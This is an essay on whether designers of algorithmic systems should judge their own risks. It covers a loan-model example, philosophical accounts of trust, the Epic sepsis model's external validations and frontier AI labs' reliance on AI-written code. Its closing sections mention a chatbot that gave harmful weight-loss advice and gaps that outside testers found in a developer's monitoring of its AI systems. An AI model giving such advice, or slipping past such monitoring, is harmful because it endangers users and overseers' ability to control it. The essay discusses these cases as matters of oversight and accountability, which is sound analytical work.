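# Trusting the Designers of Algorithmic Systems or Checking Their Work

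## Who decides whether an algorithmic system is safe enough

An algorithmic system is software that makes or shapes decisions, together with the way people use it. Programmers write the rules of some systems by hand, such as a benefits calculator that applies a statute. Other systems learn from data. A programmer supplies thousands of past cases and a procedure for fitting a formula to them, and nobody knows in advance what the formula will be. Hospitals use algorithmic systems to flag patients who are getting worse, and employers use them to sort job applications. The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, write software and carry out long tasks for users.

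Any algorithmic system can do harm, and somebody has to decide whether the danger is small enough to accept. Usually the designer decides. "Designer" here means both the people who specify, build and tune a system and the firm that employs them. They can disagree, as when an engineer asks for another month of testing that the firm does not want to pay for.

Risk, in the usual technical sense, combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this definition. Managing risk means deciding which harms count, how likely they are, what level of risk is acceptable, whether to release the system, and what to monitor once people are using it.

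### A loan model from start to finish

A hypothetical bank wants software to help it decide on personal loans of $10,000. Its data scientists use records of past loans to fit a model that estimates the probability that an applicant will default (fail to repay) within two years, based on the applicant's income, debts and repayment history. The bank lends when this probability is below a cutoff. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which advises large American banks on such models.

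The bank must first decide what counts as a failure of the model. When a borrower defaults, the bank loses money, and the borrower faces debt collection and a damaged credit record. An applicant who would have repaid but is refused goes without the loan or turns to a more expensive lender. Deciding which of these harms to count is a value judgement that no data set can settle. The Federal Reserve's guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are financial losses, errors in financial statements and poor management decisions. A bank could follow this guidance closely without counting the harm to refused applicants, although US laws against lending discrimination protect some of them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* instead recommends starting with the people a system might hurt in a particular use and including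 them in the discussion.

Estimating the likelihood of each harm is mostly a technical matter. The data scientists set aside 20,000 old loans, run the model on them and count the errors. But the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so any figure for wrongful refusals rests on an assumption about how many refused applicants would have repaid. This is one reason to accept the Federal Reserve's description of model development as "not purely a technical exercise", since the developer's judgement shapes the inputs, the assumptions and the method.

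Some error will also remain however good the model becomes, because a borrower who looked safe in March may lose a job in April. In *Trust Is Not Enough*, an essay on accountability for systems that learn from data, Emanuel Moss argues more generally that many social processes are partly random, so a system that predicts them cannot reduce its error rate below a certain level. Somebody therefore has to decide how much error is acceptable.

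For the loan model, part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose that a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $6,000. Lending to an applicant whose probability of default is *p* pays on average when

1,000 × (1 − *p*) > 6,000 × *p*,

which holds when *p* is below 1,000/7,000, or about 14%. In general the cutoff is *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from a loan that the borrower repays and *L* the loss from one that ends in default. The formula is not in dispute, but what goes into *G* and *L* depends on whose gains and losses count. If the bank adds $1,000 to *G* for the benefit to a borrower who repays, the cutoff rises to 25%. If it then adds $8,000 to *L* for the harm to a borrower who defaults, the cutoff falls to 12.5%. The model and its accuracy are the same in all three cases.

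An average error rate can also hide who bears the errors. The model might wrongly refuse 8% of creditworthy applicants overall but 20% of those with short credit histories, many of them young people or recent immigrants. A statistician can estimate that gap, but whether it is tolerable is a question of fairness, which official frameworks tend to leave open. NIST does not prescribe a "risk tolerance" (an organisation's readiness to bear risk) and advises organisations to define a reasonable level themselves where no established guideline exists.

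The Federal Reserve generally expects a bank to validate a model before first using it, which means assessing whether the model performs as it should and where its limits lie. It allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, if the bank takes more care over the model's limitations and considers controls such as closer monitoring. NIST advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risks, for instance when severe harms are already occurring, until they can manage those risks. Under both sets of guidance, someone at the bank still decides whether the need is urgent or the risk unacceptable. Users and other affected people directly bear the risk that remains after all precautions, which NIST calls residual risk.

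Conditions change after release. A recession may push up defaults, or a manager may start using the score for mortgages, for which nobody tested it. Comparing predicted with actual defaults every quarter is technical work, but someone must again choose what to compare, and that choice depends on the first decision about which harms to count. A bank that left harm to refused applicants off its list has little reason to collect data about them, so its monitoring reports will look healthy however many good applicants it turns away.

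### Who does the checking

Assessment of the loan model is first-party when the bank's own staff do it, even if they are a validation team that had no part in building the model. The Federal Reserve asks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get things changed, but these experts may still work for the bank. Assessment is second-party when someone under contract to the bank does it, such as a consulting firm, and third-party when the assessor is independent of the bank, such as a university researcher or a public authority.

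*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of AI audits in Europe, draws the lines this way and requires that a third-party auditor have no contractual relationship with the developer. Usage differs elsewhere, which causes confusion. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard on the vocabulary of product checking, a consultant who acts on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party, and "second-party" refers to someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. Raji, Xu and colleagues point out in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that some people would call a consultant "third-party" even when the company under examination hired them. They recommend looking at who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see and what happens to the findings.

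### Proof, test, audit and oversight

Checks also differ in kind, but all are meant to produce assurance. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes assurance as "justified confidence" that a system works in its context as claimed and in a trustworthy way. This confidence comes in degrees, and each kind of check supports it on a different point.

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. The bank might specify that a higher income never raises an applicant's predicted risk when everything else stays the same. That is, if applicants *x* and *y* differ only in that *y* earns more, then *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*), where *f* is the model's predicted probability of default. Suppose the model multiplies each fact about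 the applicant by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that rises with it. The proof is short: if the weight on income is zero or negative, more income cannot raise the sum or the predicted probability. For more complicated models, a computer has to do the reasoning. In either case, the result holds for every possible applicant, including kinds of people the bank has never met, but it doesn't show whether the predictions are accurate. "Verification" alone has a looser meaning. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it means confirming with objective evidence that something is true.

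A test runs the system on particular cases and measures the results. For the loan model, it measures how good the predictions were for a particular set of loans. Suppose 1,000 borrowers in the test data each had a predicted default probability of 10%. If the model is right and defaults are independent of one another, about 100 borrowers should default, and the number should fall between roughly 81 and 119 in 95% of tests. A count of 130 would be good evidence that the model understates the risk for this group. The finding applies to borrowers like those in the data and may not hold for next year's applicants, which is why the Federal Reserve's guidance mentions testing on later periods as well as on records that the developers did not use to fit the model.

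An audit is a structured examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. ISO/IEC stipulates that the requirements be set before the audit, so that the auditor knows what information to obtain. An auditor at the bank might ask whether the version now scoring applicants is the one the validation team tested, whether anyone acted on that team's objections, and how often loan officers override the score. Proofs and test results can serve as evidence in an audit, which examines the broader question of whether the bank did what its policy, or the law, required. The conclusion depends heavily on the criteria, so an auditor who measures the bank against a policy concerned only with defaults may give it a clean report without looking at wrongful refusals.

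External oversight is supervision by a body outside the designer's organisation that can demand information, order changes or stop use. In the case of the loan model, a banking supervisor decides whether the bank may go on using it, and on what conditions. The power to act on findings sets oversight apart. A supervisor that finds a fault, through the bank's own tests or new ones it commissions, can order changes, whereas a journalist who finds the same fault can only publish it. Raji and colleagues use the term more widely, for scrutiny by any outsider without employment or contractual ties to the organisation.

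The kind of check mostly doesn't determine who can carry it out. The bank's own staff can do everything except external oversight, including proofs, tests and audits. NTIA expressly accepts that an organisation may audit its own system.

### The dispute

People who would leave the judgement to designers argue mainly that designers know more about their systems. The bank's data scientists know which variables they dropped and which records they distrusted, while an outsider arrives later and sees less. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors at every leading AI company, yet they accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that company statements may benefit from insider access and that outside assessors often lack the access they need to judge risk. A shortage of qualified outsiders can be another reason to rely on designers. *Recital 125*, in the explanatory preamble to the EU's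 AI Act, cites the current experience of professional certifiers, along with the different nature of the risks, as grounds for limiting third-party assessment at least at first. Designers also bear some of the consequences of their own mistakes. A bank that underestimates defaults loses money, so it has a reason to care about accuracy even without an auditor.

The opposing view is that nobody should assess their own work, however well they know it. Brundage and colleagues describe firms that pursue capability, speed and market position while deciding when their systems are too risky to release. They argue that this puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early, and that close-knit teams may talk themselves out of their doubts. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest of their own. Raji and colleagues add that internal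 audits tend to follow the concerns of regulators and customers. A company that makes policing software naturally attends to the police who use it, but people in the neighbourhoods under surveillance may want something else. Moss concludes that where errors would affect a great many people, or a few people severely, "trusting the developer to draw the line is insufficient".

The loan example suggests that the two sides are partly talking about different decisions. The bank's staff know most about how often the model mispredicts default, and the bank bears much of the cost of those errors. But statistical skill gives the staff no special authority on whether wrongful refusals matter or how many are too many, and the bank earns most from a cutoff that ignores applicants' interests. Few people hold either position in its pure form. Brundage and colleagues present auditing as a complement to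 internal safety work. Not all the firms resist outside checks, either. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment.

In 2026, developers still usually judge the safety of their own systems. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, but its general rule for high-risk systems not tied to regulated products is that the provider assesses them "under its own responsibility", with biometrics the only exception. The United States is keeping to self-regulation for major AI developers after a White House accord in September, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The six companies in that accord have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are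 voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

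## What it means to trust a designer

A loan applicant or hospital patient usually can't inspect the software that affects them, so they depend on the people who built it. They might depend on those people's skill, their decency or their fear of being sued. Evidence of one is not evidence of the others, and philosophers have drawn distinctions that help separate them.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

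To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will perform as expected. People rely on alarm clocks and the weather as well as on each other. Reliance does not require certainty. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, points out that relying on an event only requires planning around the supposition that it will happen.

Trust is narrower than reliance. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), describes it as reliance on another person's good will, rather than on their habits, their fears or motives unrelated to oneself. She imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there and count on security guards to frighten off poisoners. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. A person who trusts can also be betrayed, not just disappointed. Immanuel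 Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them.

In Baier's analysis, A trusts B with some valued thing C and gives B discretion over how to look after it. Discretion is useful because A often doesn't know what C needs, but it is also dangerous because a surgeon or plumber can pass off bad work as an honest judgement and so keep the customer's trust. Designers can do the same, since an applicant who learns that a bank's cutoff is 14% can't tell whether the number came from careful thought or carelessness.

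Russell Hardin's account of trust requires less than good will, which is a lot to expect from strangers. In his book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), quoted by InterPARES Trust, he describes trust as the belief that the other person has their own reason to take one's interests seriously in the relevant matter. They want the relationship to continue, so they count one's interests among their own, which Hardin calls "encapsulating" them. A bank that hopes to sell a borrower a mortgage in five years has such a reason to treat her well. It has much less reason to care about an applicant it turns away, since that relationship may end with the refusal.

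Both accounts have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Hardin's with the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He fits Hardin's definition, yet the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. Other philosophers reply to Baier that we trust strangers without presuming their good will. Karen Jones, who once defended a version of Baier's view, came to worry that a definition of good will broad enough to cover such cases would be "a meaningless catchall".

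For software, a definition between the two works well enough: trust is reliance on a person or organization that one believes is competent and takes one's interests seriously. To take applicants' interests seriously, a data scientist has to treat harm to them as a reason to change the model, but she need not feel warmly toward people she will never meet.

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or body being trusted, and either can exist without the other. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him for almost two decades while he defrauded them of billions of dollars. The philosopher Onora O'Neill uses this example in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing written with the banker Bardrick, to argue that we should aim for well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, since more trust would have helped nobody. She says we should judge honesty in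 claims and commitments, competence at the relevant tasks, and reliability, which means being consistently honest and competent. In an earlier lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), she also lists motivation, which Baier and Hardin emphasize most.

These judgements concern a particular matter. Someone can sensibly trust a bank to keep her savings safe but doubt its ability to assess her creditworthiness. So polls showing how many people trust banks or technology companies are little help in deciding whether to trust one of them with a particular task. O'Neill compares relying on such polls to claiming that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, a claim she rejects.

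### Trusting a firm

Most designers work for firms, and it is not obvious that a firm can have good will, or anything like it. Baier's 1986 article includes firms among those we can trust. Jones agreed at the time. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she restricts trust to things with wills but interprets "will" generously enough to include firms and government bodies. According to Katherine Hawley's *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Baier later said her account could not easily cover organisations.

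Hawley makes the best case that reliability is all we need from groups, though she presents her arguments as tentative. Between individuals, she argues, we need the idea of trustworthiness to pick out the ways in which a person has a duty to be reliable, because nobody has a general duty to be reliable in every way that would suit others. But we can simply require institutions, or at least public ones, to be reliable in whatever matters to us. We also don't need to blame the group itself when it misleads us, because we can resent the people responsible without knowing their names, as a householder resents whoever wrote graffiti on her front door. On this view, a company's statement is like a reading from a complex machine, and the people who design and maintain the machine are responsible for its accuracy.

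Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, gives the best reply. He argues that a firm can make commitments, for instance by signing a contract, understand and act on them, and respond to reasons other people offer. On his account, these abilities make someone a proper object of trust. Confidence in a firm is also distinct from confidence in its staff. It can survive a change of personnel, and a person may think well of every employee and still expect the organisation's dysfunction to defeat them. Bennett also accepts that people can rely on a firm without trusting it. For example, someone who disapproves of profit-driven drug companies might have relied on them to develop a Covid vaccine quickly because profit drove them.

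Bennett's view fits software firms better. Hawley is most confident that we can demand reliability from public institutions, but many designers are private companies. She could reply that a dysfunctional firm is just an unreliable one, and for many purposes this would be enough. On either view, the engineers' good character isn't enough to justify trusting the firm, and an outsider also needs to know what the firm does with their warnings. The views differ more over promises. Bennett's view allows a firm's public commitment to be a reason for confidence in itself, provided there are grounds to think that the firm understands the commitment and can carry it out. On Hawley's view, the commitment deserves only as much confidence as the record of the procedures behind it supports. This difference affects how much weight to give voluntary pledges such as those that six AI developers made in September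 2026.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a small company sells software that alerts nurses when a patient is getting worse. Its developers tested the software on one hospital's records, found that it caught 80% of deteriorating patients, and published the figure. At another hospital, where nurses record vital signs less often, it catches 50%. The developers believed their claim and care about patients. They may also be excellent programmers, but they are not competent at judging whether a test result will hold at other hospitals. Baier counts incompetence among the ways of failing someone's trust, alongside negligence and ill will. A single mistake does not prove incompetence, since a careful team can miss something nobody could have foreseen, but these developers claimed more than records from a single hospital could support.

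Honest mistakes are hard for outsiders to spot. O'Neill observes that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, and they can fail to hide it. Sincere developers have nothing to hide, so questions about their motives will produce truthful, reassuring answers that don't reveal an error. Records from the other hospital would expose the mistake.

Now suppose that the developers have found the weakness themselves and need three months to fix it, but a hospital chain will sign a contract only if the software ships this month. The firm ships it and leaves the finding out of its sales material. The developers are competent, because they found the fault and know how to repair it. The firm has failed on reliability, because it behaves well only when it won't lose business by doing so, and on honesty, because it hid what it knew. If it had told the hospitals and shipped anyway, the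 dispute would be about how much risk is acceptable.

This firm is much like a shopkeeper Baier describes, who wants his customers to come to no harm, at least as long as this doesn't get in the way of his profits. His good will may be real, but we can't learn much from years of good conduct about what he will do when protecting his customers would lose him money. Hardin's account helps explain who gets hurt. The firm values its relationship with the hospital chain, which pays for the software, while the patients neither pay for it nor choose it. A developer who argued for the delay may have been trustworthy throughout, even though the firm was not.

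A perfect record raises a different difficulty. Imagine that a bank's loan model has predicted defaults accurately for five years, all of them years of low unemployment. If a recession has a 10% chance of starting in any given year, independently of other years, the chance of five years without one is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the model's easy run is nothing unusual. Compare two hypotheses: the model is sound, or it is fragile and will fail in a recession. Given the good economy, Bayes' rule says that

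odds of "sound" after the record = odds before × *P*(clean record if sound) / *P*(clean record if fragile).

Both kinds of model would predict well in good years, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. The record is good evidence that the model works in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show how the model performs in recessions. Hawley notes that judgements of reliability depend heavily on the range of situations we have in mind.

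Reliability is therefore the doubtful component, though nobody has shown that it is lacking. The data scientists may be honest and competent, and the model may perform well in a recession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who is in fact trustworthy, from justified trust, which rests, for example, on good evidence. A customer who trusts these data scientists to have built a model that survives a recession might turn out to have well-grounded trust, but the five-year record doesn't justify it. If the bank advertises that record without mentioning the economy, its honesty is also in doubt.

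### Whether checking destroys trust

According to *Baier's Hume*, a book chapter on Baier's work, trust can go wrong when people constantly test the other person, and also when they refuse to test them at all for fear of giving insult. Still, any check on a designer can seem to show that trust has already ended. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Baier calling trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The same article describes someone who trusts a colleague to drive straight home and then secretly follows the car the whole way, which no longer looks like trust.

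Some precautions don't replace trust. A parent who lends a teenager the car can buy extra insurance and still trust the teenager, because insurance limits the losses from an accident without monitoring the driver. Likewise, a hospital that trusts the developers of its alert software can still tell nurses to keep up their usual rounds. An audit is more like following the car, because it replaces some trust with checking, and how much it replaces depends on the check. Bennett describes a resident who suspects a local factory of polluting the water. She can take the company's word, read the evidence it gives to the regulator, or have the waste water tested herself. The result of her own test doesn't depend on the company's honesty. Similarly, a hospital can accept the developers' figure of 80%, read their test report, or run the software on its own records.

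The hospital that runs its own test still has to trust the developers for other things, such as telling it when an update changes the software's behaviour. But it now has better grounds for doing so, because it has seen whether their earlier claim held up. This is close to O'Neill's view that audit matters to trust only because, done well, it can support and reveal trustworthiness. People who know that someone will check have a reason to behave well, and non-experts get evidence they could not gather themselves, as long as they can understand what the auditor publishes.

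The worry that checking is insulting is strongest between friends, who may damage a friendship by demanding proof. A patient has no such friendship with a software company. She rarely does the checking herself, and can trust the software partly because the hospital tested it. Checks also help honest designers, since without them a buyer may be unable to tell these designers from competitors who are good at hiding faults.

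### The argument for leaving risk to designers

The case for leaving decisions about risk to designers rests on three premises:

1. Designers know their systems well enough to judge the risk.
2. They have sufficient reason to act on what they know and to disclose it.
3. Outside checks would add too little to justify their cost.

If all three are true of a system, the people it affects lose little when its designer decides. But judging a risk includes deciding how much harm is acceptable, and, as with the loan model, that is not a technical question. A designer who makes that decision alone may overstep like Baier's babysitter, who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it an improvement, though the parents did not entrust him with that choice. The second premise must therefore include a reason to give proper weight to the interests of the people who bear the risk.

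Honest designers who don't know enough still pass on their mistakes, and harsher penalties for lying won't help. The missing knowledge has to come from more testing, from data collected elsewhere or from people with other expertise. Sometimes nobody has it, so handing the decision to an outside auditor doesn't help either, and the remaining choice is between restricting the system and accepting a risk of unknown size.

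When designers know about a danger but have too little reason to act on it or disclose it, more research inside the firm will change little. It would do more good to give the safety staff power to stop a release, to make the firm pay for the harm it causes, or to require it to show outsiders its test results.

The third premise can fail even when designers are competent and honest. An outside check pays for itself when

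(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of a serious failure without the check, *q* the probability with it, *H* the harm such a failure would do and *C* the cost of the check. Suppose that good designers leave a 2% chance of a failure that would do $50 million of harm, and that a $300,000 review would halve the chance. The review prevents $500,000 of harm on average, so it is worth buying although nobody has done anything wrong. If the failure would do only $5 million of harm, the same review prevents $50,000 and is a waste of money. Distrust alone doesn't justify a check either. A superficial audit of a dishonest firm may leave *p* where it was and still cost $300,000.

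The argument can therefore hold for one system and fail for another. A shop that writes software to reorder its own stock will see empty shelves within days if the software orders too little, and will lose the sales itself, so an outside auditor would have little to add. The argument can also hold for only some of the risks of a single system. The bank in the loan example can judge the risk of defaults fairly well in ordinary times, but is a poor judge of the harm to good applicants it turns away.

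## Whether designers know enough to judge their own systems

People who would leave risk to designers assume that designers know their systems well enough to judge the risks. Designers do have the code and the training data, remember which versions failed and why, and see faults every day that never become public.

Epic Systems' medical-record software, which runs in more than half of American hospitals, includes a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. While testing the current version of the model, Epic found that its scores were erratic during a patient's first hour if blood count results had not yet come back, and it advised hospitals to ignore those scores. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed this advice when they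 tested the model at four health systems. Without it, they would have had to find the problem themselves. But outsiders who tested the model's first version found that Epic's figures were a poor guide to how well it would warn doctors.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient records from three health systems, dated 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model gave every patient a new score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

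In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores for 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They used clinical criteria and diagnosis codes to determine who had developed sepsis and when, and found it in 2,552 stays, or 7%. They then measured how well the earlier scores had identified these patients.

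The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709, or 67% of all sepsis cases. The patients it flagged included 183 with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an early warning could help most.

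In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh gave two reasons why Epic's model was less accurate than the company had claimed. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing habits vary. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic's figure therefore showed how well the model agreed with doctors who already suspected something. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little use to hospitals or patients.

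A later study at the same hospital suggests that the model's measured accuracy depends heavily on which predictions are counted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports how often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without, based on its scores for 77,000 adults. It did so 87% of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture. Early prediction is harder for any model, but the researchers suspect that this one was partly picking up the doctors' own suspicions from the tests and treatments they had ordered. Unfamiliar patients can't explain the drop, since the hospital was the same throughout. Nurses needed early warnings, but Epic had measured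 its model's accuracy on a different task.

The model's performance also varies between hospitals. When Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the first version at their four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at each, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. An earlier study, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, had found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A new customer could not tell from Epic's results at other hospitals where in that range its own would fall.

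Conditions can also change within a hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and the number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery. Still, Epic could not have learned from records that ended in 2015 how the model would respond to a new disease.

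Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team willing to check many patients, and that each hospital needs to tune its own. But with a higher threshold the model would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also pointed to the 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Catching them would be a benefit, though the model flagged about 38 hospital stays for each of these patients.

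A randomized trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, supports Epic better. The researchers showed the alerts to clinicians treating 285 emergency patients and silenced them for another 313, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The alerts also went to a pharmacist. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that the median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 without them. Over 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. Yasir Tarabichi, who worked on the trial, told Case Western Reserve University that studies of the score in isolation did not reflect how hospitals would use it. He has a point, since even a mediocre predictor can help if the staff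 respond well. But it took a trial in a working emergency department to show this, and Epic could not have learned it from its own development data.

Epic released a second version in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The new model uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits, after each health system had tuned it, and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own tests had found 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company's estimate was about right. The model did nearly as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Epic has since cited this independent study in a statement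 to TechTarget.

Hospitals still need their own tests. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Even then, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that one locally trained model had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions was used.

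The method of scoring can matter even more. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an untuned copy of the model at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86 when they judged each hospital stay by its highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, as staff would see them. On the hourly measure, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

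Epic now seems able to estimate its model's typical accuracy, but much of what a hospital needs to know depends on its own patients and routines. The hospital's staff are better placed to find that out than Epic or an outside auditor who visits only Epic.

### Failures the team does not imagine

A team may never think to ask a particular question, and data from more hospitals won't fix that. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that AI companies have this problem, which it calls the "familiarity blind spot". It says that in-house red teams, which try to make a system fail, consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who look for failures they can imagine. A security researcher may recognise a prompt as manipulation, while a child sees a friendly conversation and an older person with cognitive impairment can't follow it.

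If they are right, hiring more testers of the same kind will do little good. Suppose each tester has a 30% chance of finding a certain fault, independently of the others. The chance that ten testers all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But if no tester of this kind would think to look for the fault, a hundred of them will miss it too.

Williams and Scurrell support their argument with incidents from 2017 to 2026, sorted by the age of the people affected. In one from 2021, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. In another, a chatbot meant to support people with eating disorders gave harmful weight-loss advice. These cases fit the argument, but they don't show that the developers failed to imagine the danger, because a company might have foreseen it and released the product anyway under commercial pressure. Outside testers might also have missed it.

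Williams and Scurrell also report no data on who serves on in-house teams or what those teams tested. They leave future research to measure whether adding outside testers would catch more failures. Both belonged to OpenAI's network of external red teamers, so they know the work, but they are also recommending more of the kind of testing they have done. For now, the blind spot is a plausible hypothesis. A company could test it by giving its own engineers and a more varied panel the same model and number of hours, then comparing the serious faults each group found.

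The best reply is that a team's blind spots depend on who is in it, whoever employs them. A company can hire a child psychologist, and an outside team made up entirely of security engineers would have much the same gap as an in-house team without one. Williams and Scurrell's remedy includes child psychologists and specialists in ageing. They doubt that in-house teams under pressure to release will bring in such people, but that doubt is more about motives than knowledge. Epic says that doctors from leading healthcare organisations helped it choose the definition of sepsis for its second model. The blind-spot argument is a good reason to ask who did the testing, but on its own a weak reason to insist on outside testers.

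### Systems that nobody has read

When people write a system's rules by hand, a developer can trace any result to a particular line. For example, an alert might go off whenever a patient's temperature is above 38°C and their heart rate is above 90. Some learned models are almost as easy to read. Epic's first model, like the simple loan model, used fixed weights, so each weight showed how much one fact about the patient raised or lowered the score.

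Frontier AI models are neural networks, which are much harder to interpret. In a simple network, each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise. The output is a weighted sum of what the units pass on. The effect of changing one input therefore depends on which units are active, meaning that their sums are positive, and this depends on all the other inputs. Twenty units allow up to 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of active and inactive units, and the inputs can have different effects in each. Large models have billions of weights, and their developers can see every one and still not know how the model will handle a new request.

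To learn how the finished model behaves, its designers mostly have to run it and look at the results. An outsider with enough access could do the same, which reduces the designers' advantage in judging it.

Engineers could at least read the ordinary code that prepares the data, trains the model and runs the tests, but AI now writes most of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised, corrected it and approved the result. People can approve work without understanding it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks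 and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for other changes. Reviewers seem to be giving each line less attention. However, comments are a rough measure of attention, and work inside the leading companies may differ. The fall in comments on the other changes could mean that reviewers are overloaded in general, or that some of those changes contain undetected AI-written code.

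Shen and Tamkin, whom Bodkin and colleagues cite, measured understanding more directly in randomized experiments. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Experts who direct AI in a field they already know may lose less understanding than these learners did.

Most engineers rely on the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs without reading it. But a compiler translates exact instructions, while a request in English leaves many choices to the AI, and somebody needs to know what it chose. Companies can also use AI to review code and to monitor the AI systems that write it. This makes up for lost human understanding only as far as it works, and developers can misjudge how well it works too. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in a leading developer's monitoring of its own AI systems,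 and the developer then extended the monitoring.

### Examining what designers understand

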